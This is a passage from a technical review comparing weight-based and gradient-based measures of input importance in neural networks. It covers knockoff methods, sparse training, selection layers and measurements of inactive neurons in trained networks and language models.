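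The scores in this final network were close to the true coefficients. However, a network without hidden neurons is little more than a linear regression, and each score is just the weight on a direct connection from an input to the output. After a single round, when the network still had all 15 inputs and two hidden neurons, the scores were very different:

| Input | True coefficient | Signed sum, 3 inputs and no hidden neurons | Signed sum, 15 inputs and 2 hidden neurons |
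|---|---|---|---|
| xₜ₋₁ | 0.3 | 0.315 | 0.871 |
| xₜ₋₄ | −0.6 | −0.680 | −1.344 |
| xₜ₋₉ | −0.5 | −0.555 | −0.987 |
| xₜ₋₁₂ | 0 | removed | 3.498 |
| xₜ₋₁₃ | 0 | removed | 3.530 |

In the larger network, two irrelevant inputs had the highest scores. Yet the two networks had almost the same prediction error, 0.544 for the small one and 0.542 for the large one, and their predictions nearly coincided on a plot.

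Kingston and colleagues concluded that the larger network had learned the wrong relationship. But its predictions matched those of a network that did not receive xₜ₋₁₂ and xₜ₋₁₃, which would be very unlikely if these inputs had affected its output several times as much as the relevant inputs did. A saturated neuron would explain why the weights overstated the two inputs' effect, if most of the weight from them led to that neuron. Kingston and colleagues did not report the slopes, so their results cannot confirm this. If this explanation is correct, it is the failure that Song and Li describe, in a trained network with only one hidden layer.

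Their test with shuffled targets eventually removed both inputs. This suggests that weight scores are more useful when an analyst compares them with scores that arise by chance. However, the procedure takes many rounds of training, so it loses the main advantage of weight measures, which is that they require little computation.

### Different networks, different rankings

Gevrey and colleagues complained that the weight method lacked stability, but the instability could have come from the scores or from the networks. de Oña and Garrido (2014), in *Extracting the contribution of independent variables in neural network models*, examined this question using a survey in which 858 bus passengers in Granada rated 12 aspects of the service. They trained 50 networks of each size from 1 to 30 hidden neurons and chose six neurons, the size with the lowest average error. The 50 networks of that size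 differed only in their random starting weights.

De Oña and Garrido applied four methods to each of the 50 networks. With the signed sum, almost any aspect of the service could score anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent of the maximum importance, depending on the starting weights. The derivative measure was even less consistent. The other two methods, which vary the inputs, were somewhat more consistent. When they moved each input through its range, for example, the frequency of the buses always scored above 70 per cent and cleanliness always below 50.

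The derivative measure includes every neuron's slope, so leaving out the slopes cannot be the main cause of the instability. The networks probably learned different ways of making similar predictions, which can happen when several inputs carry similar information.

De Oña and Garrido reduced the problem by averaging each method's scores over the 50 networks. The four methods then ranked the 12 aspects similarly, and the rankings agreed with those that other researchers had obtained by different techniques. Fernández-Redondo and Hernández-Espinosa had averaged over ten networks for the same reason.

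Averaging weight measures over several networks also reduces the error caused by inactive neurons. If a saturated neuron inflates an input's score in one network out of ten, only a tenth of that error remains in the average. But the average is useful for questions about the data or the training procedure. It doesn't help someone who wants to know how much a particular network relies on an input, perhaps because a company is about to use that network.

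### Why small sigmoid networks suit weight measures

Other features of these studies favored weight measures. Fernández-Redondo and Hernández-Espinosa, Ben-Hdech and colleagues, and de Oña and Garrido all scaled their inputs from 0 to 1, so differences in units could not distort the scores. Most of the networks were also small. With 6 or 10 hidden neurons, an input has only 6 or 10 paths to an output, which limits the gap between absolute path sums and gradients, a gap that is huge in large random networks.

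Most importantly, each path in these networks passes through only one activation function before it reaches the output neuron. Suppose that the pre-activations of all the sigmoid neurons stay between −2 and 2. Their slopes then lie between 0.105 and 0.25, so the slope on one path is at most 2.4 times the slope on another. If the path products of two inputs differ by more than this factor, and all have the same sign, ranking the two inputs by their weights must give the correct order.

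The margin shrinks quickly as layers are added, because the slopes along a path multiply:

| Hidden layers | Largest possible ratio between the slope products of two paths |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 77 |

These are worst cases, and trained networks may be far from them, but they show why success with one hidden layer is weak evidence about deeper networks. A test with one hidden layer also cannot include a route that is blocked after it passes through an active neuron, or check the part of HVS that passes importance back from one hidden layer to another. Ben-Hdech and colleagues describe HVS for any number of hidden layers but do not state how many their networks had, so their trials cannot show whether it works in deeper networks.

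With ReLU neurons, even in a network with one hidden layer, one path may carry the full product of its weights at a given example while another carries nothing. De Oña and Garrido used sigmoids in every layer, and most of the other comparisons date from years when sigmoid and tanh neurons were standard. Weight measures could do well in such networks and still do poorly in ReLU networks of the same size.

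The problems also differ in size, since the noisy waveform data had 40 inputs while Song and Li's gene data had 1,046. With that many genes, a few large weights on inactive neurons could push irrelevant ones to the top of the ranking. A biologist who can follow up only a handful of genes would notice those errors more than the ranking's average quality.

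## Tests of weight measures in deep networks

If inactive neurons make weight scores less reliable as a network gets deeper, the failure should be easiest to see in networks with two or more hidden layers, but the results from these networks are mixed. In 2018, a method that multiplies weights through every layer found almost all the relevant inputs in simulated data. The input-weight sum, the crudest of the old measures, was later used again in deep ReLU networks. But most of these methods also change how the network is built or trained, so it is hard to tell how much of their success comes from the weights.

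### DeepPINK and knockoffs

*DeepPINK* (Lu, Fan and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for selecting inputs while limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of irrelevant inputs among those selected. The method gives every input a knockoff, a synthetic variable that has the same correlations with the other inputs as the original but adds no information about the target. A relevant input should score higher than its knockoff, while an irrelevant one should do so only about half the time.

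In DeepPINK, each input xⱼ and its knockoff x̃ⱼ feed a neuron of their own, called a filter:

Fⱼ = zⱼxⱼ + z̃ⱼx̃ⱼ

The two weights start equal and compete during training. The filter has no nonlinear activation function. The filters feed an ordinary network with two hidden layers of ReLU neurons, and each layer has as many neurons as there are inputs. An L1 penalty, proportional to the absolute size of the weights, pushes weights towards zero if they do little to reduce the error.

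After training, Lu and colleagues multiply the weight matrices from the filters to the output. This gives each filter a signed connection-weight sum, Oⱼ, and the method compares the input with its knockoff by computing

Dⱼ = (zⱼOⱼ)² − (z̃ⱼOⱼ)²

The formula contains no activation slopes. To choose the inputs, the method finds the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number of inputs with Dⱼ ≤ −t) / (number of inputs with Dⱼ ≥ t)

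is no larger than the target false discovery rate, and it selects every input with Dⱼ ≥ t. The large negative values serve as an estimate of how many irrelevant inputs have large positive values by chance.

Lu and colleagues simulated datasets with 1,000 examples and between 50 and 3,000 inputs. In the linear datasets, the target was a weighted sum of 30 relevant inputs plus noise. In the cubic datasets, it was half the cube of a weighted sum of 10 relevant inputs, plus noise. They also fed the inputs and knockoffs directly into networks without filters, then scored each input and knockoff by either weight products or DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's output with its output for a reference input, so it accounts for the activation functions. The table gives each method's power, the percentage of relevant inputs it found.

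| Data | Inputs | DeepPINK | No filters, weight products | No filters, DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Linear | 400 | 97 | 95 | 50 |
| Linear | 1,000 | 97 | 40 | 12 |
| Linear | 3,000 | 97 | 43 | 46 |
| Cubic | 50 | 98 | 89 | 90 |
| Cubic | 400 | 100 | 0 | 7 |
| Cubic | 1,000 | 100 | 16 | 33 |
| Cubic | 3,000 | 100 | 31 | 44 |

DeepPINK's false discovery rate never exceeded 13 per cent, against a target of 20. The method also did well on data on HIV mutations that cause drug resistance. For one drug, all 18 mutation positions it selected were on an existing list of mutations associated with treatment by that class of drugs.

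### Why DeepPINK tolerates errors in the weight product

An input and its knockoff share all the weights after the filter, so the comparison simplifies to

Dⱼ = Oⱼ² × (zⱼ² − z̃ⱼ²)

The factor Oⱼ² cannot be negative, so it can change the size of the difference between the input and its knockoff, or erase it if Oⱼ is zero, but it cannot reverse the difference. This is true however badly the weight product misjudges the effect of the filter.

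The filter weights themselves are a sound basis for comparing an input with its knockoff. The gradient for the input is zⱼ times the filter's effect on the output, and the gradient for the knockoff is z̃ⱼ times the same effect, so their ratio is zⱼ/z̃ⱼ at every example where the filter has any effect, regardless of which neurons are inactive.

This protects the false discovery rate. If an input is irrelevant, swapping it with its knockoff swaps zⱼ and z̃ⱼ but does not change Oⱼ, so positive and negative differences remain equally likely. But errors in Oⱼ can still change the order of the inputs and so change the method's power. Suppose ten relevant inputs have positive differences and two irrelevant ones have negative differences that are smaller in magnitude. A threshold just low enough to include all ten gives a ratio of 1/10, below the target of 0.2, so the method selects all ten. If an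 error in the weight product makes the two negative differences larger in magnitude than all the positive ones, the ratio is 3/10 at best, and the method selects nothing.

The high power in the table shows that this did not happen often, but both simulations were easy for weight products because the target depended on the inputs only through a single weighted sum. A network can fit such a target by giving every neuron in the first hidden layer incoming weights in the same proportions. Inactive neurons then reduce every input's total by the same fraction, so the ranking does not change.

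The networks without filters lack this protection, because an input and its knockoff have separate weights into the first hidden layer. DeepLIFT also lost most of its power in these networks, so their low power is not good evidence against weight products. Lu and colleagues attribute DeepPINK's advantage to the direct competition inside each filter.

On the linear data, weight products had higher power than DeepLIFT at seven of the eleven input counts, tied at two and had slightly lower power at the two largest. On the cubic data, DeepLIFT had higher power at all eleven. This difference is in the direction implied by Song and Li's argument. A network can fit a straight line with neurons that are active on every example, which makes the signed sum exact, but it needs changing slopes to fit a curve. Lu and colleagues did not report how often the neurons were active, so the cause remains uncertain.

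### The 2024 benchmark

*A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods* (Passemiers, Folco and colleagues, 2024) tested DeepPINK on much harder problems. Its main synthetic datasets each had 1,000 examples and up to 2,048 inputs, of which two to six were relevant. In the ring dataset, an example is positive if two of its inputs, plotted as a point, fall inside a ring. In the XOR dataset, an example is positive if exactly one of two inputs is above 0.5. Other datasets combine these rules, and one adds a rule based on the sum of two further inputs.

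The score is the percentage of a dataset's p relevant inputs that a method ranked in its top p, averaged over the different numbers of inputs. Even a random ranking would score about 20%, because the average includes cases with few or no irrelevant inputs.

| Method | Ring | XOR | Ring + XOR | Ring + XOR + sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPINK | 21.2 | 34.1 | 21.2 | 48.3 |
| Input gradients | 31.8 | 57.6 | 34.6 | 53.9 |
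| CancelOut, sigmoid version | 34.1 | 60.6 | 37.5 | 55.8 |
| LassoNet | 34.8 | 81.8 | 44.6 | 64.2 |
| Random forest | 100 | 54.5 | 88.8 | 85.3 |
| Random ranking (calculated) | 18 | 18 | 20 | 25 |

CancelOut and LassoNet are neural networks that learn which inputs to keep, while a random forest averages many decision trees. DeepPINK did worse than gradients on all four datasets and was barely better than chance on two of them.

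Inactive neurons are unlikely to be the main reason. The part of DeepPINK after the filters used leaky ReLUs with a slope of 0.2 for negative pre-activations, so no neuron completely blocked a path. Unequal slopes could still distort the scores, since the product of the slopes along a path through two hidden layers could range from 0.04 to 1. But Passemiers and colleagues blame unstable training. They suspected that the two layers of paired connections in their version of DeepPINK were redundant. Removing the second layer made training stable and let the network fit the XOR data with any number of irrelevant inputs, but left it unclear how to calculate the scores.

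Cancellation offers another explanation, which they do not discuss. In the XOR problem, raising one input makes the positive class more likely when the other input is low and less likely when it is high. A small network with this behaviour, for inputs centred on zero, is

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ + x₂)

The network's output is positive when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and negative when their signs differ, so reversing the sign of y gives the XOR rule. The path products of x₁ are 1, −1, −1 and 1, and those of x₂ are 1, −1, 1 and −1. Both sets sum to zero, although the network uses only these two inputs. If a DeepPINK network found a solution like this, Oⱼ would be close to zero for exactly the inputs that matter. The cubic data in the original tests could not reveal this weakness, because increasing any one relevant input always moves the target in the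 same direction.

The benchmark also shows how much any score depends on the network used. On the ring data, every neural network classified examples at close to chance level when there were more than 32 inputs. The plain network, with 16 neurons in each of its two hidden layers, could fit 1,000 examples perfectly even when all of its 64 inputs were noise. Gradients computed from such a network describe the noise it has memorised, so their low scores on the ring data cannot be used to judge gradients in general, just as DeepPINK's low scores cannot be used to judge weights.

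Passemiers and colleagues also tested the methods on 11 existing datasets by training a random forest on the inputs each method selected. Among the 21 methods, DeepPINK had an average rank of 13.0, compared with 11.0 for plain gradients. Part of the gap comes from one dataset with 100,000 inputs, where DeepPINK ran for more than three days and was ranked last. On Madelon, an artificial dataset with 20 informative inputs among 500, DeepPINK scored 0.755 and plain gradients scored 0.613.

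### A knockoff method based on penalties

*Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks* (Liao, Shi and Xie, 2026) presents a more recent knockoff method. It trains a network repeatedly with L1 penalties of different strengths and uses the results to score inputs, instead of multiplying the sizes of trained weights. Each weight's score is the strongest penalty at which it stays nonzero. The simplest filter adds up these scores over the connections that leave an input and does the same for the input's knockoff. This resembles the input-weight sum, but with each weight's score in place of its size. Another version also uses the weights in later layers.

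This change deals with part of Song and Li's objection. If training continues long enough, even a weak penalty will remove the weights into a dead neuron, so their scores should be close to zero. The same applies to weights into an active neuron whose outgoing paths are all blocked. However, Liao and colleagues stop training when the error on validation data has not improved for several epochs (passes through the data), and some useless weights may survive until then. Repeated training also takes a lot of computation.

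In this method, an input and its knockoff enter the network separately, each with its own weights into the first hidden layer, rather than through shared filters as in DeepPINK. An error in the scores can therefore change which of the two scores higher.

### Input-weight sums in sparse networks

QuickSelection, introduced in 2020, ranks inputs by their input-weight sums, which its inventors call "neuron strength". It differs from the older measure in how the network is trained. The network starts with only a small share of the possible connections, placed at random. At regular intervals, the training procedure removes the connections with the smallest weights and adds the same number of new ones elsewhere.

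An input that helps to reduce the error tends to keep its connections, while a useless one repeatedly loses them. The sum therefore reflects many rounds of selection as well as the final size of the weights. But removal is based only on size, so a large weight into a dead neuron can remain.

The original QuickSelection used an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own inputs, and needed no target. One successor combined the weight sum with gradients of the loss. Another removed inputs gradually during training and then ranked the remaining inputs by their weight sums.

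*Unveiling the Power of Sparse Neural Networks for Feature Selection* (Atashgahi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares the weight sum with the average absolute gradient in classification networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 and 100 ReLU neurons. For each of 18 datasets, the researchers selected the 100 highest-ranked inputs and measured how accurately a separate support vector machine classifier could predict the target from them. They tested fully connected networks and two types of sparse training: SET, which adds new connections at random, and RigL, which adds them where the gradient is large.

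| Training | Datasets on which gradients did better | Datasets on which weight sums did better | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Sparse, SET | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Sparse, RigL | 10 | 8 | 0 |

In an ordinary deep ReLU network (first row), the weight sum selected inputs about as well as gradients did, which is surprising because it ignores activation functions, biases and every layer after the first. Sparse training did not improve the weight sum's results relative to those of gradients. Gradients did better on text and handwritten digits under all three types of training, and weight sums did better on two sets of object and face images.

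The tests on shallow networks showed that accuracy is a lenient standard. The supplement to *Unveiling the Power of Sparse Neural Networks for Feature Selection* includes a stricter one. Atashgahi and colleagues generated data with 200 inputs, 100 of them informative, and counted how many of the informative inputs each method found. With 1,000 or 10,000 examples, weight sums found more than gradients did, in both fully connected and sparse networks. This is the clearest evidence against the view that weight scores must fail in deep ReLU networks.

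Combining the Adam optimiser with an L2 penalty may have helped the weight measures in these experiments. In Yaguchi and colleagues' experiments, this combination removed the incoming weights of most ReLU neurons. If the same thing happened here, many of the weights that Song and Li worried about would have disappeared before they could affect the ranking.

The other is that Atashgahi and colleagues added up each score over the whole of training, whereas Song and Li's argument concerns a trained network. When Atashgahi and colleagues used only the last epoch, the weight sum did worse. For fully connected networks on the text dataset BASEHOCK, accuracy fell from 90.0 to 75.6 per cent with inputs chosen by weight sums, and from 92.8 to 86.7 per cent with inputs chosen by gradients. Using only the last epoch, gradients were ahead on at least 11 of the 18 datasets. Gradient scores also benefit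 from averaging. Gyawali, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembling improves stability and power of feature selection for deep learning models*, found that these scores varied greatly between training runs and became more consistent when averaged over epochs.

### Replacing the weight sum with gradients

Liu, Atashgahi and colleagues (2024) reported a less favourable result for weights in *Supervised Feature Selection via Ensemble Gradient Information from Sparse Neural Networks*. They criticised QuickSelection for needing many epochs to identify informative inputs. Their method, GradEnFS, keeps the sparse training but replaces the weight sum with the absolute gradient of the loss, accumulated during training with more weight on recent values.

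The networks had three hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU neurons and kept fewer than 3 per cent of the possible connections. One version of GradEnFS rearranged the connections after every batch of examples and selected better inputs than QuickSelection on seven of nine datasets. Another version rearranged them after every epoch and selected better inputs on six. On Madelon, accuracy was about 75 per cent with either version and 70 per cent with QuickSelection. In further simulations with 500 inputs and known answers, GradEnFS found the largest share of the informative inputs.

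Weight sums did better in the simulations with two hidden layers and gradients did better with three, but this may not be due to depth, because the experiments differed in many other ways. Liu and colleagues added batch normalisation to the networks for GradEnFS, to improve the flow of gradients, but do not describe adding it for QuickSelection. Balduzzi and colleagues had found that batch normalisation changes how often neurons are active, at least in untrained networks. Adding it may therefore have changed how often neurons were active in the GradEnFS networks, which a test of Song and Li's claim should hold constant. The simulated data also had different proportions of informative inputs.

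### Selection layers

Another approach is to place a layer of weights directly after the inputs and train them to serve as importance scores. In the simplest design, the network multiplies each input xⱼ by its own weight αⱼ, called a gate, before the first ordinary layer. If a gate is zero, its input cannot affect the output, regardless of the biases, activation functions and number of later layers. In an ordinary network, a zero weight in a middle layer does not guarantee that any particular input has no effect.

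A nonzero gate is harder to interpret. Halving αⱼ and doubling the weights that follow it leaves the network's function unchanged, so the size of a gate means little by itself. This holds for any activation function, since none acts between the gate and those weights. A penalty on the gates alone can therefore lead training to shrink them and enlarge the next layer's weights to compensate.

Bugata and Drotár (2020), in *Feature Selection Based on a Sparse Neural Network Layer with Normalizing Constraints*, prevent this by placing two conditions on their selection layer. The layer has one neuron for each input the user wants to keep, and each neuron computes a weighted sum of all the inputs, with no bias or activation function. Each input has a variance of 1. The absolute weights into a neuron must add up to at most 1, and the variance of its output must be at least 1.

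Together, the conditions force each neuron to select a single input. If a neuron gave a weight of 0.5 to each of two uncorrelated inputs, its output would have a variance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, which is too low. Correlation between the inputs raises the variance, but the variance stays below 1 unless they are perfectly correlated. Bugata and Drotár prove that the only solutions have one weight of 1 or −1 and zeros elsewhere. During training, they replace the conditions with penalties, so the network meets the conditions only approximately, and two neurons may select the same input.

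The result shows which inputs the layer passes on, but it doesn't measure how much the rest of the network uses them. If a selected input fed only dead neurons, it would have a weight of 1 but no influence on the network's output.

In *Neural Network Machine Regression (NNMR)*, Zhang, Zhou and Song (2026) apply an L1 penalty to gates in a deep ReLU network and periodically set the smallest gates to zero. A second penalty pulls each later layer towards copying its input, which discourages offsetting small gates with large weights and allows the method to remove unnecessary layers.

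The test of the method used simulated data with 1,000 examples and 200 inputs. Only the five relevant inputs affected the output, through a complicated nonlinear formula. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of selected inputs that are relevant with the share of relevant inputs that are selected, and equals 1 for a perfect selection.

| Method | What produces the score | F1 |
|---|---|---|
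| NNMR | Gates trained with penalties on gates and later layers | 0.88 |
| SHAP | Contributions to a trained network's predictions | 0.78 |
| DeepLIFT | Differences from a reference input in a trained network | 0.72 |
| Group lasso | Weights trained with a penalty on all of an input's connections together | 0.46 |
| Deep feature selection | An older selection layer with a sparsity penalty | 0.24 |

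Training weights to act as scores evidently does not ensure good results, because methods that do this came both first and last. The last two methods used the network designs from their original papers, so differences between the networks may account for some of the gap. The details of the gates also made a large difference in the 2024 benchmark, where CancelOut scored 60.6 on the XOR data when each gate passed through a sigmoid, but only 31.8 when a softmax function made the gates share a fixed total.

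Song and Li's argument is about the weights of ordinary trained networks, so the success of a selection layer does not refute it. A selection layer's design gives its weights a meaning that ordinary weights lack. DeepPINK uses both kinds of weights. Its filter weights learn to compare an input with its knockoff, so the argument applies only to the product of its later weights, which come from an ordinary ReLU network.

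### The missing direct test

None of these studies directly tests Song and Li's explanation, which would require comparing path products with gradients on the same deep network while recording which neurons are active. Lu and colleagues compared weight products with DeepLIFT, and Atashgahi and colleagues compared input-weight sums with gradients, but neither group reported neuron activity.

Such a test would not need much computation. A researcher could train an ordinary ReLU network with several hidden layers on simulated data, calculate the signed and absolute path sums for each input, and run the examples through the network once to obtain the gradients and the state of every neuron. This would show what fraction of each input's total lies on closed paths. If the weights mainly misrank inputs that lose an unusually large or small fraction, inactive neurons are the likely cause. If the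 absolute sums misrank inputs even when all inputs lose similar fractions, the errors come from ignoring cancellation. Repeating the test with one, two, five and ten hidden layers would show whether the errors grow with depth.

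## Measurements of inactive neurons and weight size in trained networks

The reported results of the feature-selection experiments do not include how often neurons were inactive, but other researchers have counted inactive neurons to make networks easier to train or to reduce the computation needed to run them. In many trained ReLU networks, more than 70 per cent of the hidden neurons output zero on a typical example. Other experiments compare the size of a neuron's weights with the loss of accuracy when the neuron is removed, and the two match well in some networks and hardly at all in others.

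### Saturation in sigmoid and tanh networks

Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, investigated why deep networks trained poorly from random starting weights. They trained networks with up to five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each to recognise triangles, parallelograms and ellipses in small images. During training, they recorded the neurons' outputs on 300 test images.

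In a sigmoid network with four hidden layers, the last hidden layer soon saturated, with outputs close to zero. It began to recover around the hundredth pass through the data, just as the first hidden layer started to saturate. With five hidden layers, the last one never recovered. Glorot and Bengio suggest that the signals from untrained lower layers are useless at first, so training pushes them towards zero and relies on the output biases instead. Outputs near zero saturate a sigmoid but not a tanh, which is steepest there.

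Tanh networks saturated in a different order, starting with the first hidden layer and spreading upwards. Glorot and Bengio could not explain why. By the end of training, most outputs were near −1, 0 or 1, so within the same network the tanh curve was flat at some outputs and steep at others.

This mixture makes a weight score less reliable than uniform saturation would, because uniform saturation would not change the ranking of inputs by signed connection-weight sum. However, the published distributions combine all the neurons in a layer, so they do not show whether the same neurons were saturated on every image.

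### Inactive neurons in ReLU networks

Before training, about half the hidden neurons in a ReLU network output zero, as in the coin-toss model of random networks. The share is often much higher after training. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio measured it in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (2011) on four image datasets and a set of restaurant reviews. The last column gives the share of open paths, assuming every layer has the average share of zeros.

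| Data | Hidden layers | Neurons that output zero | Paths open (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 1 | 28.9% | 71% |
| Restaurant reviews | 3 | 53.9% | 10% |
| Distorted characters | 3 | 68.0% | 3.3% |
| Small colour photographs | 3 | 72.0% | 2.2% |
| Toys on cluttered backgrounds | 2 | 73.8% | 6.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 3 | 83.4% | 0.5% |

The restaurant reviews allow a comparison of networks of two depths. If the deeper network had the same share of inactive neurons as the shallow one, 36 per cent of its paths would be open. Its neurons were inactive more often, which reduces the figure to 10 per cent. In this case, the deeper network had fewer open paths than its extra layers alone would explain, which supports Song and Li's expectation that inactive neurons cause more trouble in deeper networks.

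Glorot and colleagues penalised the absolute size of the neurons' outputs, which encourages zeros, so training without this penalty might produce fewer. They also trained 200 networks on the handwritten digits with penalties of different strengths, including none. Networks with 70 to almost 85 per cent zeros had similar error rates.

### Inactive neurons in language models

Most large language models are transformers, which contain many feedforward blocks, each with a layer of hidden neurons. These models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and researchers count the neurons active for each token. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) reported that far fewer than half the neurons were active in trained ReLU transformers and found the same pattern in plain feedforward networks.

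Two papers give figures for newer models. In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) counted zeros because they wanted to save memory by not storing them. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) wanted to skip the calculations that involve zeros.

| Model | Measured by | Neurons inactive for an average token |
|---|---|---|
| 162 million parameters, before training | Zhu and colleagues | about 50% |
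| The same model, after training | Zhu and colleagues | 82% |
| Nemotron-H, 8 billion parameters | Zhu and colleagues | 92.7% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, no penalty on outputs | Cetin and colleagues | 84% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, mild penalty on outputs | Cetin and colleagues | more than 99% |

In the last model, fewer than 30 of the 5,632 hidden neurons in a block were active for an average token. It still averaged 46.2 per cent on seven reasoning tasks, compared with 46.4 per cent for a conventional model of the same size.

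Inactivity also varies between layers and between words. In the Nemotron-H layers that Zhu and colleagues list, the share of zeros ranges from 86 to 97 per cent. Cetin and colleagues found that few neurons were active for fragments of web addresses, while words such as "formaldehyde" activated many more.

Both models that Zhu and colleagues measured use a squared ReLU, whose slope is zero for a negative pre-activation z and 2z for a positive one. Two active neurons can therefore scale a small change by very different amounts, so a path product can be misleading even when every neuron on the path is active.

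Many current language models use smooth activation functions, which rarely output exactly zero. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, point out that methods based on exact zeros do not directly apply to these models. However, they found that larger models had more potential for treating weak activations as zero.

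These figures come from a very different setting from the one Song and Li discuss. Transformers also have connections that carry signals around each feed-forward block, so an inactive neuron does not block every route. But the figures show how far training can move a network away from the state in which every neuron is active and the signed sum is exact.

### Neurons that are inactive on some inputs or on all

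An average of 93 per cent inactive neurons could mean that every neuron is active for 7 per cent of tokens, or that 7 per cent of neurons are active for every token and the rest are dead. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) distinguishes between these possibilities by counting the neurons that are active for a single token, anywhere in a sequence, and anywhere in a batch. The first layer used the smallest share of its neurons over a batch and the last layer used the largest, but the layers ranked differently on the other counts.

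Most evidence suggests that different inputs activate different neurons. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* found that the inputs together may activate every neuron, although some neurons are active far more often than others. In a test of factual knowledge, *Sharing Matters* (2024) found that fewer than 10 per cent of non-activated neurons stayed inactive across all examples.

Dead neurons can still be common. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that more than 70 per cent of the neurons in some layers of a model with 66 billion parameters never activated on a large and varied collection of text. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their remaining neurons were active less often. Some of the dead neurons might respond to patterns too rare to appear in the collection, but they would still have no influence on importance calculated from that collection.

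Whether dead neurons or occasionally inactive ones do more harm to a weight score depends on what the score is supposed to describe. Consider a network with one hidden layer and independent random weights that average zero. Let p be the share of examples on which a hidden neuron is active. The average gradient multiplies each path product by the p of the neuron on that path, while the signed connection-weight sum counts every path in full. Across inputs, the expected correlation between the two is

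mean of p / √(mean of p²)

where the means run over the hidden neurons. The table applies this formula to three networks in which an average of 10 per cent of neurons are active.

| How activity is distributed | Correlation with the gradient at one example | Correlation with the average gradient over many examples |
|---|---|---|
| Every neuron is active on 10% of examples | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| A fifth of neurons are active on 40%, the rest on 2.5% | 0.32 | 0.55 |
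| A tenth of neurons are always active, the rest are dead | 0.32 | 0.32 |

For a single example, the two kinds of inactivity make weights equally misleading. Over the whole dataset, dead neurons make them more misleading, because the paths through those neurons are inactive on every example. But dead neurons are easier to correct for, since deleting them from the third network would make the signed sum match the average gradient exactly. The second network has no dead neurons, and its activity is closest to the uneven pattern that *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* describes.

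### Weight size and influence in one hidden layer

Researchers can test whether neurons with large weights have more influence by removing neurons and measuring how much accuracy falls. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit and colleagues did this with networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each network had one hidden layer of 5 to 200 neurons and was more than 90 per cent accurate. They trained some networks with an L1 penalty on the weights, some with an L2 penalty (on the squared weights) and some with no penalty, repeating each set-up ten times.

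Removing one neuron at a time can give misleading results when neurons duplicate each other. Suppose a network is 90 per cent accurate with neuron A, neuron B or both, but only 10 per cent accurate with neither. Removing either neuron alone leaves accuracy at 90 per cent, so both look useless.

Dixit and colleagues therefore removed many combinations of neurons and calculated each neuron's Shapley value, its average contribution over the different orders in which the neurons could be added. In the example, whichever neuron comes first adds 80 points and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 40.

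They compared these values with the average absolute size of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Without a regularisation penalty, the correlation was close to zero in networks with up to about 50 hidden neurons, roughly the number the task required, but it rose in larger networks. With L1 regularisation, the correlation was high at every network size.

The penalties also made the networks rely on fewer neurons. In networks with 200 hidden neurons, removing the 40 most important reduced accuracy to chance level if training had included a penalty, but only to 50 per cent if it had not. Removing the other 160 did not affect the networks trained with a penalty and slightly harmed those trained without one. Dixit and colleagues suggest that the penalties shrink the weights of unimportant neurons, and that in a small network trained without a penalty, every neuron contributes and weight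 size is a poor indicator of which contributes most.

Another possible cause is the random starting weights. If the network receives the blank pixels near the edge of the image as zeros, training without a penalty hardly changes the weights on those pixels. Each hidden neuron has 784 incoming weights but only ten outgoing ones, so these leftover weights could distort a simple average. Dixit and colleagues did not test whether inactive neurons contributed to the low correlation, so their result fits Song and Li's argument but does not confirm it.

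The result for L1 regularisation may help explain why weight products worked well in DeepPINK, which also trains with an L1 penalty on the weights. Glorot et al. and Cetin et al. instead applied their penalty to the neurons' outputs. This encourages neurons to switch off without directly shrinking their weights, so there is no reason to expect it to make weight scores more reliable.

### Weight size and influence in deeper networks

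In *Shannon observables*, Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025) compared weights and influence in ten networks with five hidden layers of tanh neurons. These networks also recognised handwritten digits, with 95.5 per cent accuracy on new images. Three of the hidden layers had only five neurons each. The researchers set each of these neurons to zero in turn and recorded how much the accuracy fell.

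The table gives the rank correlation between this fall and several measures of importance. Each correlation is based on 50 neurons, five from each of the ten networks. The weight norm is the square root of the sum of a neuron's squared weights.

| Measure | First five-neuron layer | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming weight norm | +0.36 | −0.25 | +0.27 |
| Outgoing weight norm | +0.12 | +0.57 | +0.28 |
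| Variation in the neuron's output | +0.40 | −0.25 | +0.20 |
| Average absolute output | +0.24 | −0.20 | +0.29 |
| Output multiplied by the derivative of the loss | +0.21 | +0.20 | +0.30 |
| Vulnerability | +0.47 | +0.61 | +0.83 |

The correlation between incoming weight size and influence changes sign between layers, but with 50 neurons, a correlation smaller than about 0.28 in either direction could easily arise by chance. The −0.25 is therefore not good evidence that neurons with larger incoming weights had less influence. The outgoing norm correlates positively with influence in all three layers, but strongly only in the second. Overall, weight size seems to have been an inconsistent guide to influence.

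The outgoing norm has a correlation of −0.40 when the three layers are combined, although the correlation is positive within each layer. Gutknecht and colleagues attribute this to differences between the layers. A neuron that feeds a wider layer has more outgoing weights, so it tends to have a larger norm whether or not it has more influence. Rankings by weight size should therefore compare only neurons in the same layer.

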